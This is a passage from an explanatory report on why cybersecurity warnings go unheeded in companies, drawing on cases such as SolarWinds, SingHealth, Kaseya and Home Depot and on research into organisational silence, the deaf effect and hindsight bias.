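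Surveys suggest that many directors have few chances to ask what the numbers they see are based on. *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (Milică and Pearlson, 2023) draws on a survey of 600 board members. Fewer than half served on boards that dealt with their CISO regularly, and almost a third saw the CISO only at board presentations. In a 2024 survey for Trend Micro, 79% of security leaders said they had felt pressure from the board to play down the severity of cyber risks.

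Milică worked for Proofpoint, which ran the survey of directors. Proofpoint and Trend Micro both sell security products. Both surveys recorded what people said about their relationships but didn't compare board slides with the underlying findings, so they can't show how often serious warnings fail to reach the board.

### Lawyers and the written record

A candid security report can become evidence in a lawsuit. The most damaging passages in the SolarWinds complaint came from employees who were trying to get problems fixed, such as the engineer who wrote about the VPN. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* described the industry's fear that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses. The dismissal removed that threat for Brown, but the SEC said it was not promising to treat other cases the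 same way.

Lawyers who review a draft for the board are right to ask for precision, because "We have been breached" is a serious statement to put in writing if nobody has confirmed it. But their edits can turn "the attacker probably copied the user database" into "the company is investigating suspicious activity", which is safer to write and much less likely to alarm a director.

These three cases provide less evidence of lawyers weakening warnings than of the other ways a warning can weaken. No public document from them shows a lawyer softening a warning before it reached the board. Zatko alleged that executives wanted an oral report, but his claim concerned executives in general, not lawyers. Yahoo's lawyers failed by not inquiring enough. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher, the company also kept the information from its auditors and outside counsel, who could have assessed whether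 it needed to tell investors.

Yahoo's case shows why a company might regret keeping sparse records. More than two years later, a committee of its board could not establish how clearly the security team had told others about the stolen files. A dated report with a list of recipients would probably have settled the question. It might have helped the plaintiffs, but it could also have cleared people who had passed on the warning properly.

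### Who the security chief reports to

Many CISOs report to the chief information officer, who also has to keep systems running, finish projects on time and stay within a budget. A serious security finding can interfere with all three and reflect badly on the department that built the system. Moving the CISO elsewhere does not necessarily help. At Equifax, the security chief reported to the head of legal, which contributed to a divide between security and the people who ran the company's systems.

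At Twitter, Zatko reported directly to the chief executive, the arrangement that critics of the usual structure often recommend. But Agrawal had been chief technology officer until he became chief executive in November 2021, so he was hearing criticism of systems he had recently overseen. Zatko's direct line to him was therefore not independent, though this doesn't show that Agrawal misled the board.

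A security chief can have competing goals even without pressure from a boss. At SolarWinds, Brown assessed the company's weaknesses, could approve risk acceptances, and was its main public spokesman on security. He was also primarily responsible for the Security Statement that customers read before buying, according to the SEC. An internal report that contradicted the statement would have created work and embarrassment for Brown, who also had to decide whether to send it to his superiors.

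Research offers at most weak evidence that a CISO's reporting line affects outcomes. In the 2014 edition of the *Global State of Information Security Survey*, which PwC ran with the magazines CIO and CSO, companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 46% higher financial losses from incidents and 14% more downtime than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The figures are self-reported, and companies that give their CISO a more senior position may also spend more on security or employ better people, so the difference may not be due to the reporting line.

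*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) used public records and found fewer reported breaches at companies whose top management team included an IT executive. That supports giving technical staff a voice in top management, but an IT executive is often the person reformers want to separate the CISO from.

Higgs, Pinsker, Smith and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach, although the link weakened as committees became more established. Companies may create these committees because they expect trouble, and attentive directors may discover and disclose incidents that others miss, so the link doesn't show that the committees caused breaches. Judging a reporting line by the number of known breaches has the same problem, because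 better reporting can raise the count.

### Waiting for confirmed harm

According to the SEC, staff following SolarWinds' incident response plan reported an incident to the executives responsible for public disclosures only if it had affected more than one customer. The company's 2020 warnings never met that threshold.

In June 2020 a US government agency told SolarWinds that its newly installed copy of the Orion software was trying to contact unknown websites. Brown thought the attacker might already be in the agency's network, or that someone might be studying Orion for use in larger attacks. He called the incident "very concerning", but the company's investigation did not find the cause.

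In October a security company reported similar activity. Security staff at SolarWinds noticed the similarity, and somebody forwarded Brown an email that pointed it out. On a call in November, the customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen this behaviour in Orion before. An employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied."

The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had treated these as two incidents with one customer each, so neither met the threshold, although together they would have. A third customer, also a security company, found the malicious code in December and told SolarWinds' chief executive on 12 December. Brown connected all three cases almost immediately.

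Judge Engelmayer dismissed the claim that SolarWinds's disclosure controls were unlawful. The company had a system for reporting incidents, and in his view misjudging two of them did not prove that the system was deficient. That is a sensible limit on legal liability, but a system that meets the legal standard can still be poor at warning executives.

The threshold was based on how many customers had already been harmed, but the danger was how many more might be. Thousands of organisations ran Orion, which brought in 45% of SolarWinds' revenue that year. In June, staff could have told executives that one customer was affected, that nobody knew why, and that a fault in Orion itself would expose all the others. All of this was known or easy to infer at the time, without proof of an attack.

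The rules for telling investors also depend on a judgement about harm. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. If a company also uses materiality to decide what to tell its board, the decision falls to people below the board, who may have only part of the evidence. At Yahoo in 2014, executives could have honestly applied that test to 26 targeted users and concluded that there was nothing to report.

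## Why staff stop warning and managers stop listening

The SolarWinds manager who sent Timothy Brown the same slides twice, more than a year apart, was more persistent than many employees would have been. People often don't give a warning even once if they expect it to achieve nothing or get them into trouble. Managers can also receive a clear warning and carry on as before. These failures reinforce each other, because brushing off one report discourages the next, and managers who hear few reports have little reason to think anything is wrong.

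### When employees keep quiet

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave the name "organisational silence" to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They described it as a collective condition, in which a whole workforce comes to share the view that speaking up is unwise.

NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account for general readers, traces employees' silence to the beliefs that speaking up will bring negative repercussions and that it will make no difference. A promise not to punish anyone addresses only the first belief.

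They cited a magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. They also interviewed MBA students who had jobs, and 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage in its summary of a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin. That study was based on interviews with 40 full-time employees, so the 85% may represent only 34 people.

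Those employees' third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that raising an issue would change nothing, according to research by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern. The main strength of the interviews is that they were about real workplaces. But the issues ranged from ethics to improving workflow, and people may hold back a suggestion about workflow more readily than a warning about a dangerous flaw.

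Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied when people do speak up. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing with the boss, without suffering for it. The supervisor at SingHealth's contractor weakened that belief by saying that a false alarm would look bad on the person who declared it. But psychological safety alone is not enough. Andrew Harris at Microsoft was evidently willing to argue with senior people, and by his account they listened politely, but he had no sign that arguing would change the decision.

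*A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a study of silence in teams, says that research in this field usually assumes employees deliberately weigh how effective and how risky it would be to speak. SingHealth's incident manager seems to have made this calculation in 2018. He told the inquiry that he had asked himself what he would get out of reporting, according to HRD's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry*. Other people may never weigh the decision, because they learned in an earlier job that it is unwise to bring bad news to a superior and have not questioned it since.

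Who will get the blame also affects whether people report bad news. *Reporting bad news on software projects* describes an experiment in which American and South Korean participants played someone with bad news about a software project. Some could shift the blame. This made a significant difference to the Americans' willingness to report, but the researchers did not find the same effect among the Koreans. Because the participants had no real job at stake, the experiment is better evidence that blame and culture matter than of how often people stay silent.

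Some attempts to improve reporting can make it worse. CBIA's *So How's the Project Going?*, a Connecticut business association's summary of research on status reports, warns against assuming that a senior executive in charge will bring problems to light. Staff were less inclined to report accurately the more powerful they thought a project's leader was. Audits could also increase misreporting. When some staff tried to thwart auditors' questions, the auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, and the staff then misreported even more.

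### Surveys of security staff

The most recent figures on security staff come from Bitdefender, which sells security software. They cover pressure to hide a breach from outsiders, a narrower subject than silence inside an organisation. *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) reported that roughly half of 1,200 IT and security professionals had experienced a breach or security incident in the previous 12 months. Of that half, 55.2% (about 330 people, or 28% of the whole sample) said that someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential even when it should have been disclosed.

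Sussman, writing for Bitdefender, compared the result with 42.0% in 2023 and 57.6% in 2025 and called the latest figure a plateau, but the surveys are less alike than this comparison suggests.

| Year | Sample | Told to keep a breach quiet | Group that the percentage describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 400 people, at companies with 1,000 or more employees | 42.0% | Everyone surveyed |
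| 2025 | More than 1,200 people, at companies with 500 or more employees | 57.6% | Everyone surveyed |
| 2026 | About 1,200 people | 55.2% | The half who had experienced an incident |

The descriptions of the earlier groups come from Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) and Bitdefender's announcement of its 2025 results. If they are accurate, the comparable figure for 2026 is 28%, which would be a steep fall rather than a plateau, but they may be loosely worded. The countries changed too. The 2023 survey included Spain but not Singapore, which had the highest rate in 2025, at 75.7%. The first two surveys also covered only managers and above, while Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026) describes an equal split between decision-makers and practitioners such as analysts and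 engineers.

Respondents also judged for themselves whether a breach should have been reported, so some may have counted a lawyer's request to say nothing for a week while investigators worked. In 2023, 30% said they had actually kept a breach confidential, which is harder to explain away.

Even so, several hundred people said that their employers had wanted a reportable breach kept quiet. Someone told to keep a breach quiet will probably expect the next piece of bad news to be unwelcome too. Josh Armstrong, a manager in Bitdefender's own security operations centre, told Sussman that in a culture of silence employees can wait hours before admitting that they clicked on something harmful, which gives an attacker time to get established.

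### The deaf effect

Researchers who study failing IT projects have asked why companies keep spending on a project after being told it is in trouble. The deaf effect is a decision-maker's failure to heed such a report, whether by ignoring it or by overruling it. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) used a role-play to test an existing theory of what makes whistle-blowers effective.

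Cuellar's *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* describes an experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each student played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it back for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person making the report was and whether reporting problems was part of that person's job, which researchers call role prescription. Reporting problems is part of an internal auditor's job, for example, but not that of a programmer on another team. Cuellar also measured how risky the students thought the situation was and how much risk they liked to take. Students who saw the report as relevant were more willing to change course.

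*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014), another laboratory study, found that people ignored bad news when the reporter lacked credibility or had a job that did not include reporting it. They judged the message from such a reporter less relevant and the project less risky, which made them more likely to go ahead. Men perceived less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the report.

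*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar's doctoral dissertation based on three laboratory experiments and a case study, adds two conditions that make the deaf effect more likely. One is an illusion of control, in which managers overestimate their power to keep a project on course. The other is a workplace that managers see as highly political, where a warning can look like a move against a rival.

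The same small group of researchers produced all of this work with similar methods, so the results don't independently confirm one another. The main experiment used students, who had no budget, customers or reputation to protect. An executive has more reason both to take a warning seriously and to resist it, and the experiments can't show which matters more. Credibility and an official role don't guarantee that managers will listen, either. The inspector general at the US Office of Personnel Management had both, and the agency still left serious findings unresolved for years.

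### When it is reasonable to doubt the messenger

Giving less weight to an unreliable source is sensible up to a point. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A trusted tester would report a flaw in 90% of cases where one exists and 10% of cases where none does, so a warning from that tester should raise the manager's estimate to 50%. A colleague with a grudge might report a flaw in 60% of cases where one exists and 40% of cases where none does, so a warning from that colleague should raise the estimate only to about 14%.

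But a 14% chance of a real flaw is still high enough to justify a quick test. If the test would take two days of an engineer's time, it is worth running whenever an undetected flaw would do more damage than losing about 14 days of the same work, assuming the test would find the flaw and lead to a repair. The manager can distrust the colleague completely and still have someone run the test, because the colleague's motives can't affect the result.

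When a warning comes from someone managers distrust, they may therefore have to deal with that person's conduct, but they also have to find out separately whether the warning is true.

### The 2014 flaw in SingHealth's records system

In 2014 Zhao Hainan worked for IHiS, SingHealth's technology contractor. He believed he had found a loophole in the electronic medical records software from Allscripts, an American company. He emailed Epic, a competitor, and invited it to get in touch if it wanted to use the information to increase its market share. IHiS dismissed him for this.

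Chong Yoke Sin, who was chief executive of IHiS at the time, told the committee of inquiry in 2018 that the email was "clearly reprehensible behaviour", according to *SingHealth COI hearing* (Lim, 2018), a news report that a blogger reposted. She said the ethical breach had concerned her, and that she had considered the matter "primarily a disciplinary issue and not an IT security issue". She did not find out from Zhao what the loophole was, but she said she had told two people to check the system for vulnerabilities.

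Kwek Mean Luck, Singapore's solicitor-general, gave the inquiry a different account of what followed. He said in his opening statement that IHiS had known about the vulnerability since 2014 and that nobody had acted on it (Siew, 2018, *Hackers got to SingHealth through a series of slip-ups, vulnerabilities, COI told*). Both accounts could be right if Chong gave the instruction and nobody carried it out or reported back to her.

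Her choice of people may not have helped, because neither was well placed to judge the claim on its merits. One was the director who had put the records system in place and would have been checking her own work. The other was Zhao's immediate supervisor, who had just seen a member of his team try to help a competitor.

The Cyber Security Agency thought it highly probable that the 2018 attackers had used this vulnerability to steal the login they needed for the records database. Fixing it in 2014 might have closed that route. The attackers might still have reached the records, since they were skilled and had ten months in the network to look for another way in.

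Chong's view of Zhao's conduct is easy to defend, because an employee who offers a competitor a weakness in a working hospital system puts patients at risk, and most employers would dismiss him. But the misconduct also made the flaw more urgent, because someone outside the company had heard that it existed. IHiS could have opened a disciplinary case against Zhao and, on the same day, recorded the loophole as a finding with a different owner and a repair date. Instead, the matter seemed closed once he had gone.

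### Kaseya's former employees

Staff at Kaseya warned their own leaders. Kaseya, a Miami company, makes software that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers remotely. In July 2021 REvil, a Russia-linked criminal group, used Kaseya's Virtual System Administrator (VSA) product to spread ransomware. Kaseya's chief executive said the attack hit 50 of its customers directly, along with 800 to 1,500 businesses that those customers served.

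A week later, Bloomberg's *Kaseya Failed to Address Security Before Hack, Ex-Employees Say* (2021) reported that five former employees said they had raised wide-ranging concerns, including outdated code, weak encryption and a failure to patch regularly, with company leaders several times between 2017 and 2020. Two said executives had heard VSA was so old and full of problems that the company should replace it. One said he sent leaders a 40-page memo in early 2019 and Kaseya fired him about two weeks later. He believed his repeated warnings were the reason.

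All five spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared for their careers. Kaseya declined to respond, citing a policy of not discussing personnel matters or the criminal investigation.

Outsiders confirmed much of what the former employees said about the software. Marcus Murray, founder of Truesec, a Swedish security company that helped victims of the attack, said its staff found severe, exploitable vulnerabilities in VSA within a few hours. Krebs on Security (2021) found that Kaseya's customer service portal had remained vulnerable until that July to a flaw first identified in the same software six years earlier.

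The evidence that leaders knew is weaker because it comes mainly from the former employees, although their accounts overlap and one customer's experience fits them. Brian Weiss, who ran an IT firm in California, said hackers had exploited VSA in March 2018 to attack 35 of his customers. He said he used database logs to prove to Kaseya that the hackers had got in through its software, and that nobody at the company followed up.

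The reason for the firing is the least certain part. The two-week gap suggests retaliation, but only one side has given its account. A court hearing a retaliation claim would want to know why Kaseya dismissed the man, and even an accurate memo would not establish that. The memo could also be right even if Kaseya had a legitimate reason to fire him.

Kaseya's managers might also have doubted their employees' motives. In 2018 the company laid off some American developers and moved work to Belarus, and four of the former employees said they had seen this as a possible security problem because of the country's ties to Russia. That may have sounded to an executive like people defending their jobs. But one former employee also said that Kaseya stored customers' passwords as readable text on outside platforms, and a manager could have checked this by looking, whatever the employee's motives.

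Kaseya treated some later messengers better. In April 2021 volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure told the company about several holes in its software, and they later praised it as "very cooperative". The deaf-effect experiments would predict that managers take the institute more seriously than a frustrated developer, because its purpose is to report flaws. It could also go public, which an employee bound by a non-disclosure agreement could not easily do. Kaseya had fixed some of the holes but not all when REvil struck. REvil exploited a flaw that had received its official identification number on 2 April, about three months before the attack.

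### Home Depot's security team

In September 2014 Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, confirmed that thieves had compromised about 56 million payment cards. Former members of its security team then told The New York Times that managers had dismissed their concerns for years. They asked not to be named because they still worked in the industry, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014), which carried the story. They said the company relied on outdated software, scanned the systems holding customer data irregularly and responded slowly to early threats.

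SC Media's *Home Depot ignored security employees’ vulnerability warnings* reports that the company's antivirus software dated from 2007 and that its scans covered only a dozen or so computers in certain stores. One former employee was worried enough to tell friends to pay in cash.

Several staff recalled that when they asked for new software and training, managers kept giving the same reply, which Gizmodo quoted as "We sell hammers." The managers meant that security was not what the company was for, and they did not dispute that the systems were weak. In the terms of Lee and colleagues' study, they judged the message irrelevant, so a better technical argument would probably not have helped.

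Former employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, particularly after a disaster, but internal documents obtained by reporters support their accounts. Consultants urged Home Depot several times between August 2013 and February 2014 to turn on a protective feature in security software it already had. One consulting firm wrote in October 2013 that switching off a firewall had left the company's computers vulnerable. The software sometimes raised false alarms, which was a reason for caution, but two former security managers said their supervisor had told them to keep costs and downtime low at the expense of security.

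Poremba (2014) reported in *You Should Never Ignore IT Security Warnings* that Home Depot hired Ricky Joe Mitchell as its senior security architect in 2012. After his previous employer fired him, Mitchell had sabotaged its network in revenge, taking it offline for 30 days. He was indicted while working at Home Depot and kept his post until he pleaded guilty in January 2014. An executive who learned this might well have wondered about the rest of the security department, but Mitchell's crime concerned another company's network, and anyone could check the age of Home Depot's antivirus software without relying on him.

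Fortune (2014) praised the company's chief executive, Frank Blake, for taking full responsibility afterwards instead of publicly sacrificing the executives who had failed to keep the thieves out. That was probably fairer than the way Equifax later singled out a manager over one email, but it did not show which managers had turned down which requests.

By then some of the people who had made those requests had left. Former employees said the department had struggled with turnover for about three years, and some members of the team had left as managers dismissed their concerns. With each departure, Home Depot lost someone who knew its weaknesses and had been willing to point them out.

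## How far hindsight and missing records distort the lessons

Nearly every account of an ignored warning starts with a disaster. Home Depot's former employees, for example, spoke to reporters after thieves had taken the card data. An investigator works backwards from a known breach through years of emails, audits and alerts, and in a large company that search will almost always find someone who warned of something similar. If a company has a backlog of recorded flaws like Equifax's, at least one is likely to be near whatever route an attacker takes. A sceptic can therefore argue that investigators would find ignored warnings even if ignoring them were usually sensible.

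### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The classic experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975 and are reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Fischhoff picked that ending at random from four, so most of these students read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

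In one comparison, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons with different events and endings. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won. An old email about an unpatched server can likewise seem more important once attackers have used that server.

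Fischhoff then asked a second group to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. A third group guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points. This last task most resembles an investigator's job of judging what an analyst or manager could have seen at the time.

Witnesses can also misremember what they thought. In a related study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and later tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A former employee who sincerely remembers predicting a breach may have written something much more tentative, so a dated memo is better evidence than a recollection.

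In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff says that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the missed warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter thought critics had underestimated how hard it was to pick out the real signals among the irrelevant ones. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgements of blame. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about whether a city should pay a bridge operator to watch for floods in winter. The students had to favour hiring one only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, because the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. Among students who heard the case as a planning hearing, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence as a trial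 after a flood, and 57% of them held the city responsible for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference. Hindsight may not explain the whole gap, because a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants. The failures, in 2024 and 2025, also looked at whether symptoms of depression affected the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons, physicians and voters, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on one experiment, but breach investigators may not be off by the same 10.8 points.

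### The companies nobody investigates

Hindsight can distort the reading of any single case. Studying only cases where the result has already happened creates a separate problem, called selection on the outcome. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a year, and that 24 of those 30 had left a serious warning unanswered. To tell whether unanswered warnings are more common among breached companies, we also need to know how many of the other 970 left one unanswered. The table gives two possibilities for that number.

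| | Breach | No breach (if warnings make no difference) | No breach (if warnings matter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning left unanswered | 24 | 776 | 376 |
| No such warning | 6 | 194 | 594 |

In one hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 800 had left a warning unanswered and 3% of them suffered a breach, the same rate as among the rest. In a second group of 1,000, only 400 had left a warning unanswered, and 6% of them suffered a breach, compared with 1% of the others. The post-mortems would be identical for both groups, with an unanswered warning at 24 of the 30 breached companies.

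Investigators mostly study breaches that followed a warning. They find few breaches without one, because a determined search usually turns up some kind of warning. They don't study companies that had no breach, because nobody commissions an inquiry when nothing happened.

Insurers know more about those companies, since most of their customers make no claim in a given year. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts the frequency of claims in Europe and the UK at very roughly one to five per 100 policies between 2020 and 2025. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports that customers of another insurer, Coalition, were 33% more likely to file a claim if they had one unresolved critical vulnerability. If 2% of customers without such a vulnerability filed a claim in a year, about 2.7% of those with one would. Leaving a known weakness open is therefore associated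 with more harm, but in this example more than 97% of the companies that did so would still make no claim that year. Their managers could easily conclude that the warning had been exaggerated.

### Comparing breached companies with the rest

Direct comparisons between companies can also mislead. Companies often buy more security after an attack, so the best-protected ones can appear to be the most often attacked. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) found this pattern in an official survey of Israeli businesses.

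The researchers avoided this problem by using a general warning that some firms had heeded. In June 2017, Israel's National Cyber Directorate published more than 140 pages of security guidance. The researchers used a survey of firms, run from 2020 to 2021, that covered whether they knew of the guidance and had followed it. Of the 993 that knew of it, 384 said they had followed it fully. The researchers assumed that these firms had generally taken their extra precautions before the 12 months the survey covered, and compared them with the rest to estimate the effect of precautions. For the riskiest firms, which were large and used e-commerce and cloud services, they estimated that adopting six basic precautions, such as prompt updates and two-factor login, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

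That estimate may be too high. Before adjusting for size or industry, 42% of the firms that fully followed the guidance had to handle an attack, compared with 49% of the others. The firms that followed it averaged only about one more of the survey's 20 precautions. The method attributes the difference to the precautions, but firms that follow official advice may also be careful in ways the survey did not ask about. An "incident" could also be an attempted attack that the security team dealt with. Still, the unadjusted comparison suggests that firms that acted on the warning fared somewhat better, whichever of their habits was responsible.

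*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) compared Canadian businesses with and without incidents and found that no individual security measure, from anti-malware software to access controls, significantly predicted whether a firm had an incident. Large firms were about six percentage points more likely to have one than small firms. The study did not try to establish causes, and if firms bought security measures after an attack, that could have hidden the measures' real benefits.

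Knowing that a firm has a tool also doesn't show how well the firm uses it. Equifax, for example, had both a scanner and a traffic monitor. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that breaches became less likely as companies installed detection software on more of their computers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* likewise concluded that how firms carry out a measure matters more than whether they have it. It ranked patching speed second among the measures it reviewed, behind reducing the number of ways into a network from outside. This ranking is some of the best support for the view that slow repairs cause harm, because the data include companies that were not breached.

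Individual examples of heeded warnings are hard to interpret. TransUnion began patching Struts within days, and the New York police turned off the login feature that Andrew Harris had warned them about, but nobody can say whether attackers would otherwise have broken in. A prevented breach has no victims, so it leads to no inquiry. Only comparisons between groups of organisations can show that acting on warnings helps, and such comparisons are still scarce. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments lack the measurements to tell which security practices work, or even whether cybersecurity is improving.

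### Breaches that leave no report

Breach records are also incomplete, because many companies avoid writing down what went wrong. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people about how this happens, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people in insurance.

After a breach, an American company with cyber insurance usually first calls its insurer's emergency line, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hire them on the company's behalf, mainly to keep the findings confidential. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents, but the law partly protects communications made for legal advice and material prepared for a court case. Lawyers hope this protection will cover an investigation they direct.

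Courts have not always let companies keep breach reports confidential. After a ruling on a report about a breach at the bank Capital One, some lawyers decided it was safest to have no report at all. One lawyer told the researchers that about 75% of their cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and at least 75% now did not. An investigator said that clients' lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. These figures are individual participants' estimates, but most of the lawyers also said they discouraged formal reports.

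When investigators did write a report, lawyers sometimes edited it. One investigator recalled a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". Most lawyers preferred to pass on recommendations orally or in slides, since a written list of missing precautions would help anyone suing the company. Some were equally cautious before a breach. After a penetration test produced terrible results, one lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. The researchers thought that lawyers rarely changed the technical substance of such tests. Even so, given these habits, the lack of any document showing that a lawyer softened a warning at Yahoo, SolarWinds or Twitter is weak evidence that it never happened.

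Besides fearing lawsuits, the lawyers complained that some reports were incomprehensible to non-specialists or used loaded phrases such as "a flagrant culture of non-compliance". Most did not believe that companies were less likely to follow oral advice than written advice. Investigators were more doubtful that oral advice worked as well, and one pointed out that IT directors can use a written report to get money for repairs.

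Woods and colleagues interviewed staff at most of the law firms and investigation firms that regularly work with American cyber insurers, so their description of the process is probably sound. They are less sure about its effects, because participants had an interest in defending their own professions and the study did not measure whether companies without a written report suffer more attacks later. The pattern may also be largely American. Woods told The Stack that the extreme version is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less.

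Most of the other evidence comes from the same people, so it isn't an independent test of the original findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), a law journal article, argues that worries about confidentiality often make it harder for companies to learn from attacks. In Team Cymru's later interview, *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*, Woods, who now works for Coalition, explains why lawyers direct investigations.

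Hindsight makes faint warnings look clear to investigators. Real warnings also go unseen when reports are missing. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect different breaches. Hindsight matters most in famous cases, where an inquiry or a court obtained the documents. Reports are missing mostly for ordinary breaches that end in an insurance claim.

Woods and colleagues suggested that insurers could start by asking for written reports on small incidents that are unlikely to reach court. They also considered giving investigation reports special legal protection, which would make it safer to write candidly but harder for customers to win compensation.

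### Was ignoring the warning wrong at the time?

Ignoring a warning was a mistake if acting on it would have been worth the cost, judged by what people knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Acting is justified when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of harm, r is the share of that risk that acting would remove, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of acting. The chance and the cost must cover the same period.

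The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, proposes a similar rule for courts in its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). Security is unreasonable if a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a breach has probability p and would cause a loss L, a precaution that cuts the expected harm by a fraction r saves p × r × L.

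Suppose an engineer reports a weakness that has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss. A repair would cost $600,000 and remove 70% of the risk. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.7 × $50 million, or $700,000, so the company should make the repair. If the chance is only 1%, the saving falls to $350,000 and the company can reasonably decline. The repair breaks even at a chance of about 1.7%.

Hindsight can easily make a 1% risk look like a 2% risk, a difference few security teams can detect. Fischhoff calculated that telling students an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they assigned to it. If an investigator's estimate shifted as much after a breach, a manager who had sensibly put the risk at 1% and declined the repair would look negligent. Fischhoff did not test outcomes this rare, but he found a stronger effect for less likely ones.

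The other numbers are just as uncertain. If Coalition's 33% figure reflected cause and effect, fixing a company's one critical vulnerability would remove about a quarter of its risk of a claim, well short of the 70% in the example. The size of the loss depends on whether customers' losses count along with the company's, and the Sedona Conference would count both. If only $20 million of the $50 million fell on the company and it ignored the rest, it would save just $280,000 in expected losses, even at a 2% risk, and would not fix the weakness.

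The test is therefore most useful when every plausible set of numbers leads to the same decision. Suppose that patching Equifax's dispute portal would have cost $100,000 and only halved the risk of a $10 million loss, a small fraction of what the company eventually paid. Patching would still have been worthwhile if the risk was above 2%, a low threshold for a flaw with the highest severity score. Microsoft's refusal to warn its AD FS customers is harder to judge this way, because plausible estimates of the risk and the cost could support either decision.

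Investigators can treat the outcome as some evidence of how likely it was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that courts have failed to consider systematically what an outcome reveals about how likely it was beforehand. Suppose an engineer had put the chance of a breach at 20% and a manager at 1%, and their estimates seemed equally credible. A breach would make the engineer's figure 20 times as credible as the manager's. That inference is fair if both had written down their estimates in advance, but it shows only that the manager was probably wrong, not that the manager was careless.

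### Lessons that survive the objection

Criticizing a company for breaking a rule that already applied to it does not require guessing how likely a breach was. The Sedona Conference proposes that courts presume a company's security was unreasonable if the company broke a law requiring a specific precaution. A company that ignored an industry custom would have to justify itself, for instance by showing that the usual precaution was not worth the cost.

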